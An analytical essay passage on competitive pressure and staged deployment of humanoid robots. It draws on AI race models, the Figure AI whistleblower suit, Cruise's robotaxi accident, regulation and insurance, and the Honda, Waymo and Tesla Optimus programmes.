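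The dilemma disappears if accidents are likely enough.

| Chance that a rushing company causes the accident | A's best choice if B is cautious | A's best choice if B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rush (63 against 50) | Rush (40.5 against 27) |
| 30% | Stages (50 against 49) | Rush (24.5 against 21) |
| 50% | Stages (50 against 35) | Stages (15 against 12.5) |

Neither company goes slowly when the chance is below 29%, and above 40% going slowly is the best choice whatever the rival does. Between those values, each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other. At 30%, A should go slowly only if it is at least 78% sure that B will too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns general AI rather than robots, adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that rushes because it fears its rival will rush may therefore make that more likely.

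These values depend on how much a company gains by being first. If *w* is the share of the market that goes to a company that rushes alone, and *p* is the chance that it causes the accident, caution is stable when

*p* ≥ 1 − 1/(2*w*)

and is best whatever the rival does when *p* ≥ 2*w* − 1. With a 55% share, the two values are 9% and 10%. With a 90% share, they are 44% and 80%. Few developers would put their chance of discrediting the whole field as high as that. If they put it at 1%, caution is stable only when rushing wins a company no more than 50.5% of the market.

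### A race with many competitors

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which each competitor chooses how careful to be. They focus on the race to build the first true AI, but suggest that the model also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

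If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each faces the same trade-off. Cutting *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so:

*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

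| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More rivals and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous, and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When everyone knows the ranking, the leading team takes only as much precaution as its lead over the second allows, which is very little in a close race. More rivals can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For example, when the importance of skill (μ) is 4 and the level of enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7%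 to 4.0%.

Unlike these teams, humanoid makers are not in a race where one winner takes everything. AgiBot had about 30% of the world market in 2025 and Unitree had 26%, according to Counterpoint Research. Humanoid makers also don't all suffer equally from an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every competitor a payoff of zero after a disaster, but a humanoid that falls on a child mainly hurts the child, and then the company that made the robot.

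Developers can report how a robot fell without revealing how close they are to building a better one, so the result about knowledge is not a good argument for keeping accidents secret.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes more bleakly that competitors in general AI race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In the extreme case, a rival will deploy anyway and the disaster is equally likely and equally bad for everyone whoever deploys first, so holding back protects nobody. This reasoning doesn't apply to humanoids, because a maker that holds back keeps its own robots from hurting people, even if a rival's robots are already on sale.

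### Gruendel v. Figure AI

The most detailed public account of commercial pressure inside a humanoid company comes from a lawsuit and so far consists of allegations. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure dismissed several safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

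Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's claim that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or risk assessments for its robots when he arrived. He says executives approved a safety plan but disliked written product requirements, and that the company cut the plan back after investors had seen and liked a fairly thorough version. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* reports that Gruendel dates the cuts to the month a large funding round closed, and that he warned they could look fraudulent.

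In July 2025, Gruendel measured how hard the robot could hit and calculated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. The suit also includes the accident with the refrigerator door. Gruendel believed near misses were happening and nobody was tracking them. He pressed for an emergency stop button, which he says the company first supported and then largely abandoned. Figure dismissed him in September, less than three months after giving him a raise.

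Figure denies all this. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company cited a vague change in business direction at the time. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), published in December, reports that none of the claims has been tested at trial and mentions no counterclaim.

Even a verdict might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. One of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation, as DDG explains in an analysis of the suit, so he could win even if his belief was mistaken. Another treats a dismissal within 90 days of an internal complaint as retaliation unless the employer rebuts that presumption. Figure could win by proving poor performance without showing that its robots were safe.

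If Gruendel is right about the plan, the investors were willing to pay for a careful company and did not ask for less safety, but they could not see whether the company stayed careful afterwards. Investors could protect themselves by releasing money only when an outside inspector confirms that the robots have passed a gate.

Figure has kept growing. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, says it has "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, and that its factory could build about 40,000 a year at full capacity. Thubron cites a company forecast of more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. In September 2026, Figure reported that its software had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where it had not trained. Nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations. Adcock hopes that a robot will be able to do several hours of chores in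 any home by about May 2027, but says Figure won't sell to consumers until it has proved that the robots are safe and reliable.

### American and Chinese makers

Adcock names "the collective China" as Figure's closest competitor. Chinese makers are well ahead in numbers of robots, and in 2025 AgiBot alone had more than six times Tesla's share. Chinese companies had developed more than 400 robot models by July 2026, over half of the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

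The leading American companies have a lot of money. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy $3.5 billion of computing from the British company Nscale. Adcock is betting that more data and computing will produce one robot brain that is good at almost any physical job. If he is right, the first company to build it could win a large share of the market, and companies abandon caution most easily when being first could bring such a large reward.

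However, much of the competition is inside China. More than 140 Chinese manufacturers released humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). A truce between Washington and Beijing would still leave these companies competing for the same malls and factories.

The Chinese government has added to the haste by pushing to get humanoid robots to work well before most of the rules for them exist. In June 2026, the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a programme to put humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of the year, and to build the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000. The ministry proposed its plan for at least 100 humanoid standards only in August, with a target date of 2028.

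### How Cruise lost its place

In the payoff table, one company's accident ruins both companies. But the history of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suggests that the company responsible may bear most of the loss.

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

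Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo kept its permits and is still carrying passengers.

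Haste only partly explains why Cruise, which had spent billions to get ahead, ended up with no robotaxi service. The car's fault appeared after a crash that someone else had started, and much of the harm to the company came from how it dealt with regulators. But the fleet was already large when the fault appeared.

Suppose that an accident ruins only the company that causes it, and its rival takes the whole market. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of competition in AI, similarly assumes that only developers who ignore safety bear the risk, while careful ones spend more and progress more slowly. In the two-company example, a cautious company facing a hasty rival should now stay cautious if the chance of an accident is above 24%, compared with 40% before, because it can wait for the rival to ruin itself. But at 10%, rushing alongside the rival is worth $49.5 million, against $37 million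 for waiting. Cruise's fate should therefore deter companies that think a ruinous accident is fairly likely, but companies in a hurry tend not to think so.

### Which rules limit pace?

A rule that forbids rushing would give each company in the first table $50 million instead of $40.5 million, so both have a reason to welcome it as long as it also binds the other.

California's permits for self-driving cars come closest to such a rule. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. It needs separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The company must state where and in what conditions its cars will drive, and must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. In 2025, the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for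 ordinary cars. By the rule of three, driving 50,000 miles without a given type of failure rules out only rates above about one per 17,000 miles, so mileage alone would be a weak safeguard.

The permits set no standard limit on the number of cars, but officials can slow a company down. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department had the company halve its fleet. More recently, the department banned Waymo from freeways. It can limit one company's pace and operating conditions without stopping the others.

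A similar system for humanoids would be easiest to run in shopping malls, parks and hospitals, where inspectors can walk in. Officials cannot easily count the robots in private homes, whereas every car has a number plate and roads are public.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for a robot's design but doesn't limit how many a maker can sell once the model complies. Before selling a model, the maker must assess its hazards, meet the regulation's safety requirements and declare that it complies. An outside body must examine a machine if its safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. Lawyers can argue over whether this covers a network that stops learning before the sale, and a maker may avoid the question by keeping learned software out of the safety functions. Authorities can order a dangerous product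 off the market, but many robots may already be in use by then.

China's rules for humanoids are newer and also focus on the product. The national system of February 2026 divides future standards into six groups, from computing and limbs to safety and ethics. The August draft adds methods for grading robots' abilities. On 2 December, the industry ministry proposed the nine mandatory standards described earlier and gave the public one week to comment. According to N1, the science ministry's guidelines for robot research are not a binding product standard.

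None of these Chinese documents appears to limit how many robots a maker may release or how quickly. Officials could use the grades to stage deployment by allowing only robots above a certain grade into nurseries or hospitals. Three of the largest makers, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, are among the main drafters of the ethics standard. These companies know the machines better than any official does, but they also have an interest in rules that their present robots can meet.

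To control the pace of deployment directly, a country could use an adaptive speed limit with a separate cap for each maker. If 140 makers could each have 700 humanoids in use, the country could still have 98,000 in total. But a faulty update from one maker could reach only 700 of them, as long as the makers did not all buy their software from the same supplier. A maker could earn a higher cap by passing its gates, so a rival's carelessness would not keep a careful company small.

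### Liability and insurance

Liability rules let a company choose how fast to deploy but make it pay for the harm it causes. In the first example, suppose a company that rushes must also pay compensation if it causes the accident. The payment must be at least $135 million for caution to be the company's best choice whatever its rival does. That is more than the whole market is worth, and a start-up would probably go bankrupt before paying it. A company that could not pay even $50 million has little reason to care if it owes $135 million instead.

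Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer would charge at least $13.5 million in advance to cover a 10% chance of that payment. The company would then face this cost while it was still deciding how fast to deploy. The $5 million of cover that California requires for self-driving cars would be far too little in this example. Insurers would also have to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk with few past claims as evidence. Until they can, they could ask for evidence from each stage before covering the next, which would work much like a permit.

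According to an April 2026 article on Mondaq, employers in the United States must keep workplaces free from serious "recognized" hazards. This duty does little to address unforeseen failures until the first accident. The article also raises the question of who would be accountable if a humanoid injured a worker: the site's operator, the maker, the integrator who set up the robot's routes, or all of them. It advises companies to settle this in their contracts. If they don't, each may expect another to pay for precautions.

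New European Union product liability rules cover products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. But unless a member state decides otherwise, a maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Some unforeseen failures will qualify for this defence, so the rules give makers a stronger reason to prevent discoverable defects than to search for unforeseen ones.

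### Does a country that regulates alone lose its industry?

If a rule binds A but not B, A's expected earnings in the first table fall from $40.5 million to $27 million, and B's rise to $63 million. The objection therefore holds for a rule that restricts a country's own makers while they compete with foreign makers for the same customers.

It is much weaker for a rule about where and how robots may work. California's permits and the EU's regulation apply to every company that wants to operate or sell there, wherever it builds its machines. A foreign maker cannot undercut a local one by skipping the required tests, but it could gain experience in a country with looser rules and arrive later with a better robot. A government can reduce this disadvantage by letting makers collect data in fenced cells and laboratories, and restricting only robots that can reach the public.

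California has required permits for self-driving cars for over a decade, while Arizona and Texas long required much less. Waymo still stayed in California and built one of its largest services there. The engineers and investors were already in the state, so this shows only that permits don't necessarily drive an industry away.

Some countries would also lose more than others by acting alone. China accounts for about 95% of humanoid robot shipments, by IDC's count, so it could slow most of the world's production by itself, and its makers would lose little ground to foreign competitors. If the United States restricted only its own makers, it would slow production of about one robot in twenty, and Chinese companies might take those sales. Conditions on the use of robots inside the United States would apply to those made by Unitree, a Chinese company, as well as those made by Figure, an American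 one.

Governments already restrict trade in these machines for reasons other than safety. Global Times reports that from 29 December, Chinese exporters will need licences to ship certain legged robots, joints and software. The commerce ministry says these have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The US government has taken steps to limit some imports from China. Governments could use a similar licensing system to decide, on safety grounds, whether a fleet of robots may expand.

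Separate national rules add costs, since a maker may have to pass a different test in every market. The plan for China's mandatory ethics standard does not adopt any existing international standard. Common tests such as those planned in ISO 25785-1 would make it easier for countries to coordinate, but that standard is not due until 2028. Meanwhile, a city or country that wants slower expansion can start with the sites it already licenses, such as nurseries, care homes and amusement parks, and require every maker to pass the same test before its robots enter.

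## Programmes that take decades

Humanoid robots can also spread slowly without any rule or precaution, because they are hard to build. Honda worked on them for more than thirty years and never brought one to a mass market. This slowness protects people only until the technical problem is solved.

### Chosen and forced delay

A delay is forced if the robot cannot yet do its job, or costs far more than the job is worth. It is chosen if customers would take the robot as it is but the developer holds it back. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the company would start selling the robot as soon as its engineers finished it, which would suggest the delay is forced.

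Suppose two companies each have 100 robots at work. One will not add more until it has a year of data on falls, and the other is waiting for a robot hand that lasts. Judged only by their robot counts, they look equally careful. If a supplier offers both a durable hand, the first company stays at 100 until it has the data, while the second can expand as fast as its factory allows.

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, clearly made the first kind of choice. Around 2013 it had a system that drove on freeways while the person behind the wheel supervised, and employees tried it on their own trips. Cameras inside the cars recorded some of them napping or putting on make-up at high speed. Google dropped the product and worked on cars that need no supervisor. It could probably have sold the system, since Tesla began selling a similar one in 2015.

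Many delays have more than one cause. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, was already in production in December 2026 when Elon Musk told shareholders that the company was going slowly on sales. Owners would need software to recover a car that got stuck, as MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports. Tesla had a good reason to choose this delay, but it may not have been free to sell many cars anyway. American rules generally require a brake pedal and allow a maker at most 2,500 exempt cars a year, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026).

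A company can also delay for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2026 Musk put off showing the third version of Tesla's humanoid robot because competitors would copy it frame by frame, according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026).

| | Honda's humanoids | Waymo | Tesla's Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1986 | 2009 | 2021 |
| First regular use by outsiders | Leases in the early 2000s | Driverless rides open to the public in 2020 | Expected around the end of 2027 |
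| Scale reached | About 100 ASIMOs | More than half a million rides a week | Several hundred robots built a week, mostly for Tesla's own use |
| Main reason for delay | Forced: ability and cost | Both | Forced: hands, durability and software |

### Honda's 36 years

Honda's first walking machine, E0, was a pair of legs that took about five seconds per step. Ten years later the company unveiled P2, which walked smoothly and carried its own battery and computers, but stood 182 cm tall and weighed 210 kg. Honda then made its robots smaller. ASIMO appeared in 2000, and the last version, from 2011, was 130 cm tall and weighed 48 kg. If the centre of mass is at half the robot's height, a falling P2 releases about 1,870 joules and the last ASIMO about 306.

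Honda leased a few ASIMOs to companies and museums as guides and receptionists. They could climb stairs and kick a ball, but mostly in places their operators had prepared. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, many people in Japan asked why the country's most famous robot could not help. ASIMO could not cope with rubble, and Honda built other machines for that work. Honda ended ASIMO's development in 2018, and the robot gave its last regular show at a Tokyo museum in March 2022.

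Honda had little choice about most of this delay. Shrinking the robot probably made it safer, but Honda never had to decide whether to hold back a product that many people wanted. Its experience also provides little evidence about safety. If 100 ASIMOs each performed for an hour a day, 300 days a year, for ten years, they accumulated 300,000 robot-hours, which a fleet of 100,000 robots would match in three hours.

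### Waymo's seventeen years

Some of Waymo's slowness was forced too. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. The public in Phoenix could first ride without anyone at the wheel eight years later, and the service took another six years to reach half a million rides a week.

The company also held back services it could have sold. Its employees began riding driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in early 2024, but the public had to wait until November 2025. The trouble with freeway construction still emerged after the public launch, so a deliberate delay does not guarantee that a fault will appear before release.

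Waymo has compared its driverless cars with human drivers in similar conditions over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, Fortune reported in November. The analysis is the company's own, but a gap this wide over this distance is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because even if it contained none, it would be only about as long as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. An average over all miles also barely reflects the evening when hundreds of cars stopped in San Francisco, because a stalled car that blocks an ambulance does not count as an injury crash.

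A humanoid maker can stage its releases as Waymo did, with employees before customers and one kind of place before another. Comparing the robots' safety with people's, as Waymo does with human drivers, would be harder because nobody keeps good records of how often people hurt someone while carrying laundry or stacking boxes. Waymo could also keep a trained driver in the car for years, ready to brake within a second or so, whereas no supervisor can catch a 70 kg robot that has started to fall.

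### Optimus: promises and results

Tesla announced Optimus in 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume and showed a working prototype a year later. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (2026) recount several of Musk's early forecasts. Others come from the October 2025 call with analysts, which Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) summarises.

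| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots built in 2025 | "Several hundred" in use by January 2026 |
| Before 2026 | Other companies use Optimus in 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
| October 2025 | Near-final prototype shown in early 2026 | Latest version still not public in October 2026 |
| October 2025 | High-volume line towards the end of 2026 | Running by October 2026 |
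| By September 2026 | Perhaps a million robots in 2027 | At least a year needed just to reach that rate |

Musk said in January 2026 that the several hundred robots were "primarily for learning, not productive tasks", as quoted by International Business Times. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) reports that the newest version had still not been seen in October.

Construction of the factory has stayed closer to schedule than development of the robot. Tesla's car business has a history of meeting production targets late. Musk wanted to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017, and the company reached that rate the following summer, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A regulator would be unwise to assume that Tesla will never reach its large production targets for robots.

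Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, confirms that the company had removed the Model S and Model X car lines from its factory in Fremont, California, and was installing the first lines for its Optimus robot. On 21 October Tesla announced that production had started. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), the company wrote that the new robots were the first of production quality and proved the manufacturing process "suitable for a commercial product".

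Musk said on a call that the software, electromechanical design and reliability of Tesla's Optimus robot were still unsolved, and that the robot must not wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The hand is the hardest part because its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Musk expects solutions around the end of 2027, when the first outside companies should receive robots for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. Lambert points out that every humanoid maker is struggling with the same three problems, which supports the view that technical problems forced the delay.

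For now, Tesla is keeping its robots in fairly safe conditions. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do set tasks in supervised, tightly controlled areas. The version for sale will have to meet stricter durability and reliability thresholds, although Tesla does not appear to have published the figures.

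### The training fleet

Tesla collects driving data from millions of owners' cars, but no comparable fleet of humanoid robots exists. Musk therefore wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that practise tasks in what he calls the Optimus Academy. They will first learn by watching people, then generate their own data through practice, according to *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tesla had already told shareholders in its second-quarter report that the first robots would go there.

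The larger figure, 20,000, exceeds the number of humanoids that all makers installed in 2025. At 500 robots a week, Tesla would need 20 weeks to build 10,000 robots and 40 weeks to build 20,000. If 10,000 robots worked ten hours a day for a year, they would accumulate 36.5 million robot-hours. If a given kind of failure never occurred in that time, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 12 million hours, with 95% confidence.

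Tesla's robot academy could provide excellent evidence about broken fingers, dropped objects and falls while few people are within the robots' reach. It also answers much of the argument that developers need early sales to get training data. But the academy cannot show how a tired night-shift worker will treat the robot, and Tesla chose the fleet's size to train software. A developer can run a large fleet for that purpose and still ship before anyone has analysed the failures.

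### A factory built before the design is settled

Tesla designed its Fremont line for a million robots a year and is preparing a second factory in Texas for ten million in the long term, according to Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots* (2026), which cites the company's quarterly report. On the October call, Musk said that most of the Fremont line was in place but parts of the robot's design were still changing. He thought it would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" to reach 20,000 robots a week, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026).

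Building the factory early changes the decision about whether to expand. In the two-year example, a full fleet was worth $100 million a year if it was sound and lost $200 million a year if it had a serious fault. With a chance *q* of a fault, one year of full deployment is worth:

100 − 300*q* million dollars

If the company must first pay $25 million for a production line and can recover the cost only from that year's robots, it should go ahead when *q* is below 25%. Once it has paid for the line, the money is spent whatever it decides, so the limit rises to 33%. If an idle line also costs $20 million in wages and payments to suppliers, the limit rises to 40%. The company now has a reason to accept a greater chance of a fault, even though the robots are no safer.

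Tesla has several commitments of this kind. It cleared the old car line in 46 days and in September certified three suppliers for mass production, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. It cannot easily go back to making the Model S and Model X, though their sales had fallen to roughly 30,000 a year. Musk has also told shareholders that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, so a long pause would be embarrassing as well as expensive.

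The faster a factory builds robots, the more of them will have a fault by the time it is discovered. At 20,000 robots a week, a part that wears out after a month would be in about 87,000 robots before the first one failed. The knee gear from the earlier example, which slips after 400 days of work, would be in more than a million. Holding deliveries for 100 days without stopping production would leave about 286,000 robots in storage. At $20,000 each, the low end of Musk's price forecast, they would be worth $5.7 billion.

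There are still reasons to build some capacity early. A production line can introduce faults, such as a badly seated bearing, that tests of hand-built prototypes would not reveal. Tesla's robots also stay inside the company for now, so making more of them does not yet expose the public. The company has also shown that it can slow its spending. In October it cut planned capital expenditure for 2026, across all its businesses, from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, Asianet Newsable reports.

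Waymo's arrangement was more flexible. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars. Its June 2026 recall covered nearly 3,900 cars, less than 5% of that total. Because the deals set maximum numbers and the carmakers owned the factories, Waymo could expand much more slowly than planned without leaving a plant of its own idle. A humanoid maker that wants its own factory could get some of the same flexibility by limiting production to a few hundred robots a week until the design has passed its gates. Technical problems currently hold Tesla's output to about that level, but Musk intends to raise it as soon as is technically possible.

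### Keeping the stages going

A programme that lasts decades needs someone to pay for stages that earn little or nothing. Honda had profits from its cars, and Waymo had Google's advertising revenue. Tesla had more than $45 billion in cash and investments in October and has arranged to borrow up to $30 billion. But its quarterly profit had fallen 43% in a year, partly because of spending on AI and Optimus, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

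If a programme's funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, the programme has only a 17% chance of lasting as long as Waymo has, and about a 2% chance of lasting 36 years, as Honda's did. Waymo therefore makes patience look more likely to succeed than it is. Cruise lost its funder, and companies that ran out of money earlier have mostly been forgotten.

Experienced people leave as well. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project for years, left in 2016, and Milan Kovac, who led Tesla's Optimus robot programme, left in June 2025. If 15% of a team leaves each year, only a fifth of the original members remain after ten years. Their successors don't always know why a speed limit or check was introduced. They may drop one that still matters, or keep one that has become dangerous, as Waymo did with its confirmation requests. Developers can reduce this risk by recording the failure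 each limit or check guards against and the evidence that would justify removing it.

New hardware and software also make old evidence less relevant. Suppose a programme collects 10 million robot-hours a year, and each yearly redesign leaves half of the earlier record useful. The useful record is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … million hours, which never exceeds 20 million. After 17 injury-free years, the programme would have logged 170 million hours. By the rule of three, the whole record would rule out injury rates above one in 57 million hours, but the useful part would rule out only rates above one in 6.7 million.

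Optimus will face this problem within a year. Tesla plans to fit a new chip, with about ten times the computing power, around April 2027, according to Tesla Mag. A robot that gets the chip then and works ten hours a day will have run on it for about 2,700 hours by the end of the year. Earlier records of finger wear should remain useful if the hand and its movements stay the same, but records of how the robot reacts to people will be less useful if Tesla uses the extra power to run a larger learned policy. The company could preserve more of its evidence by running the old software on the new chip first.

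### Is one more year a small price?

Defenders of caution can reply that another year of testing matters little in programmes this long, and that people who have waited 17 years for a technology can presumably wait one more. The extra year would add 3% to Honda's programme, 6% to Waymo's and about a sixth to the time from Optimus's announcement to its planned delivery.

But the years already spent on development do not make another year of delay a smaller loss. The delay is better compared with the years of use ahead. Suppose humanoids will be useful for 40 years, until something better replaces them on a fixed date, and there is a 10% chance that an accident soon after release will end the programme. A year of testing takes away one of the 40 years, but it makes up for that loss if it cuts the chance of the accident to about 7.7%. Avoiding injuries is a further reason to wait.

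Waiting is harder to justify for a company that might lose its funding in the meantime. If there is a 5% chance of that during the extra year, the testing must cut the chance of the accident to below 3%. If there is a 10% chance, no test could make up for the lost benefits, and only the injuries avoided could justify the wait. An extra year is therefore much less risky for a rich company than for a start-up, unless the start-up can earn money from the current stage while it tests for the next. Waymo did this when it carried paying passengers on city streets while only its employees rode on freeways.
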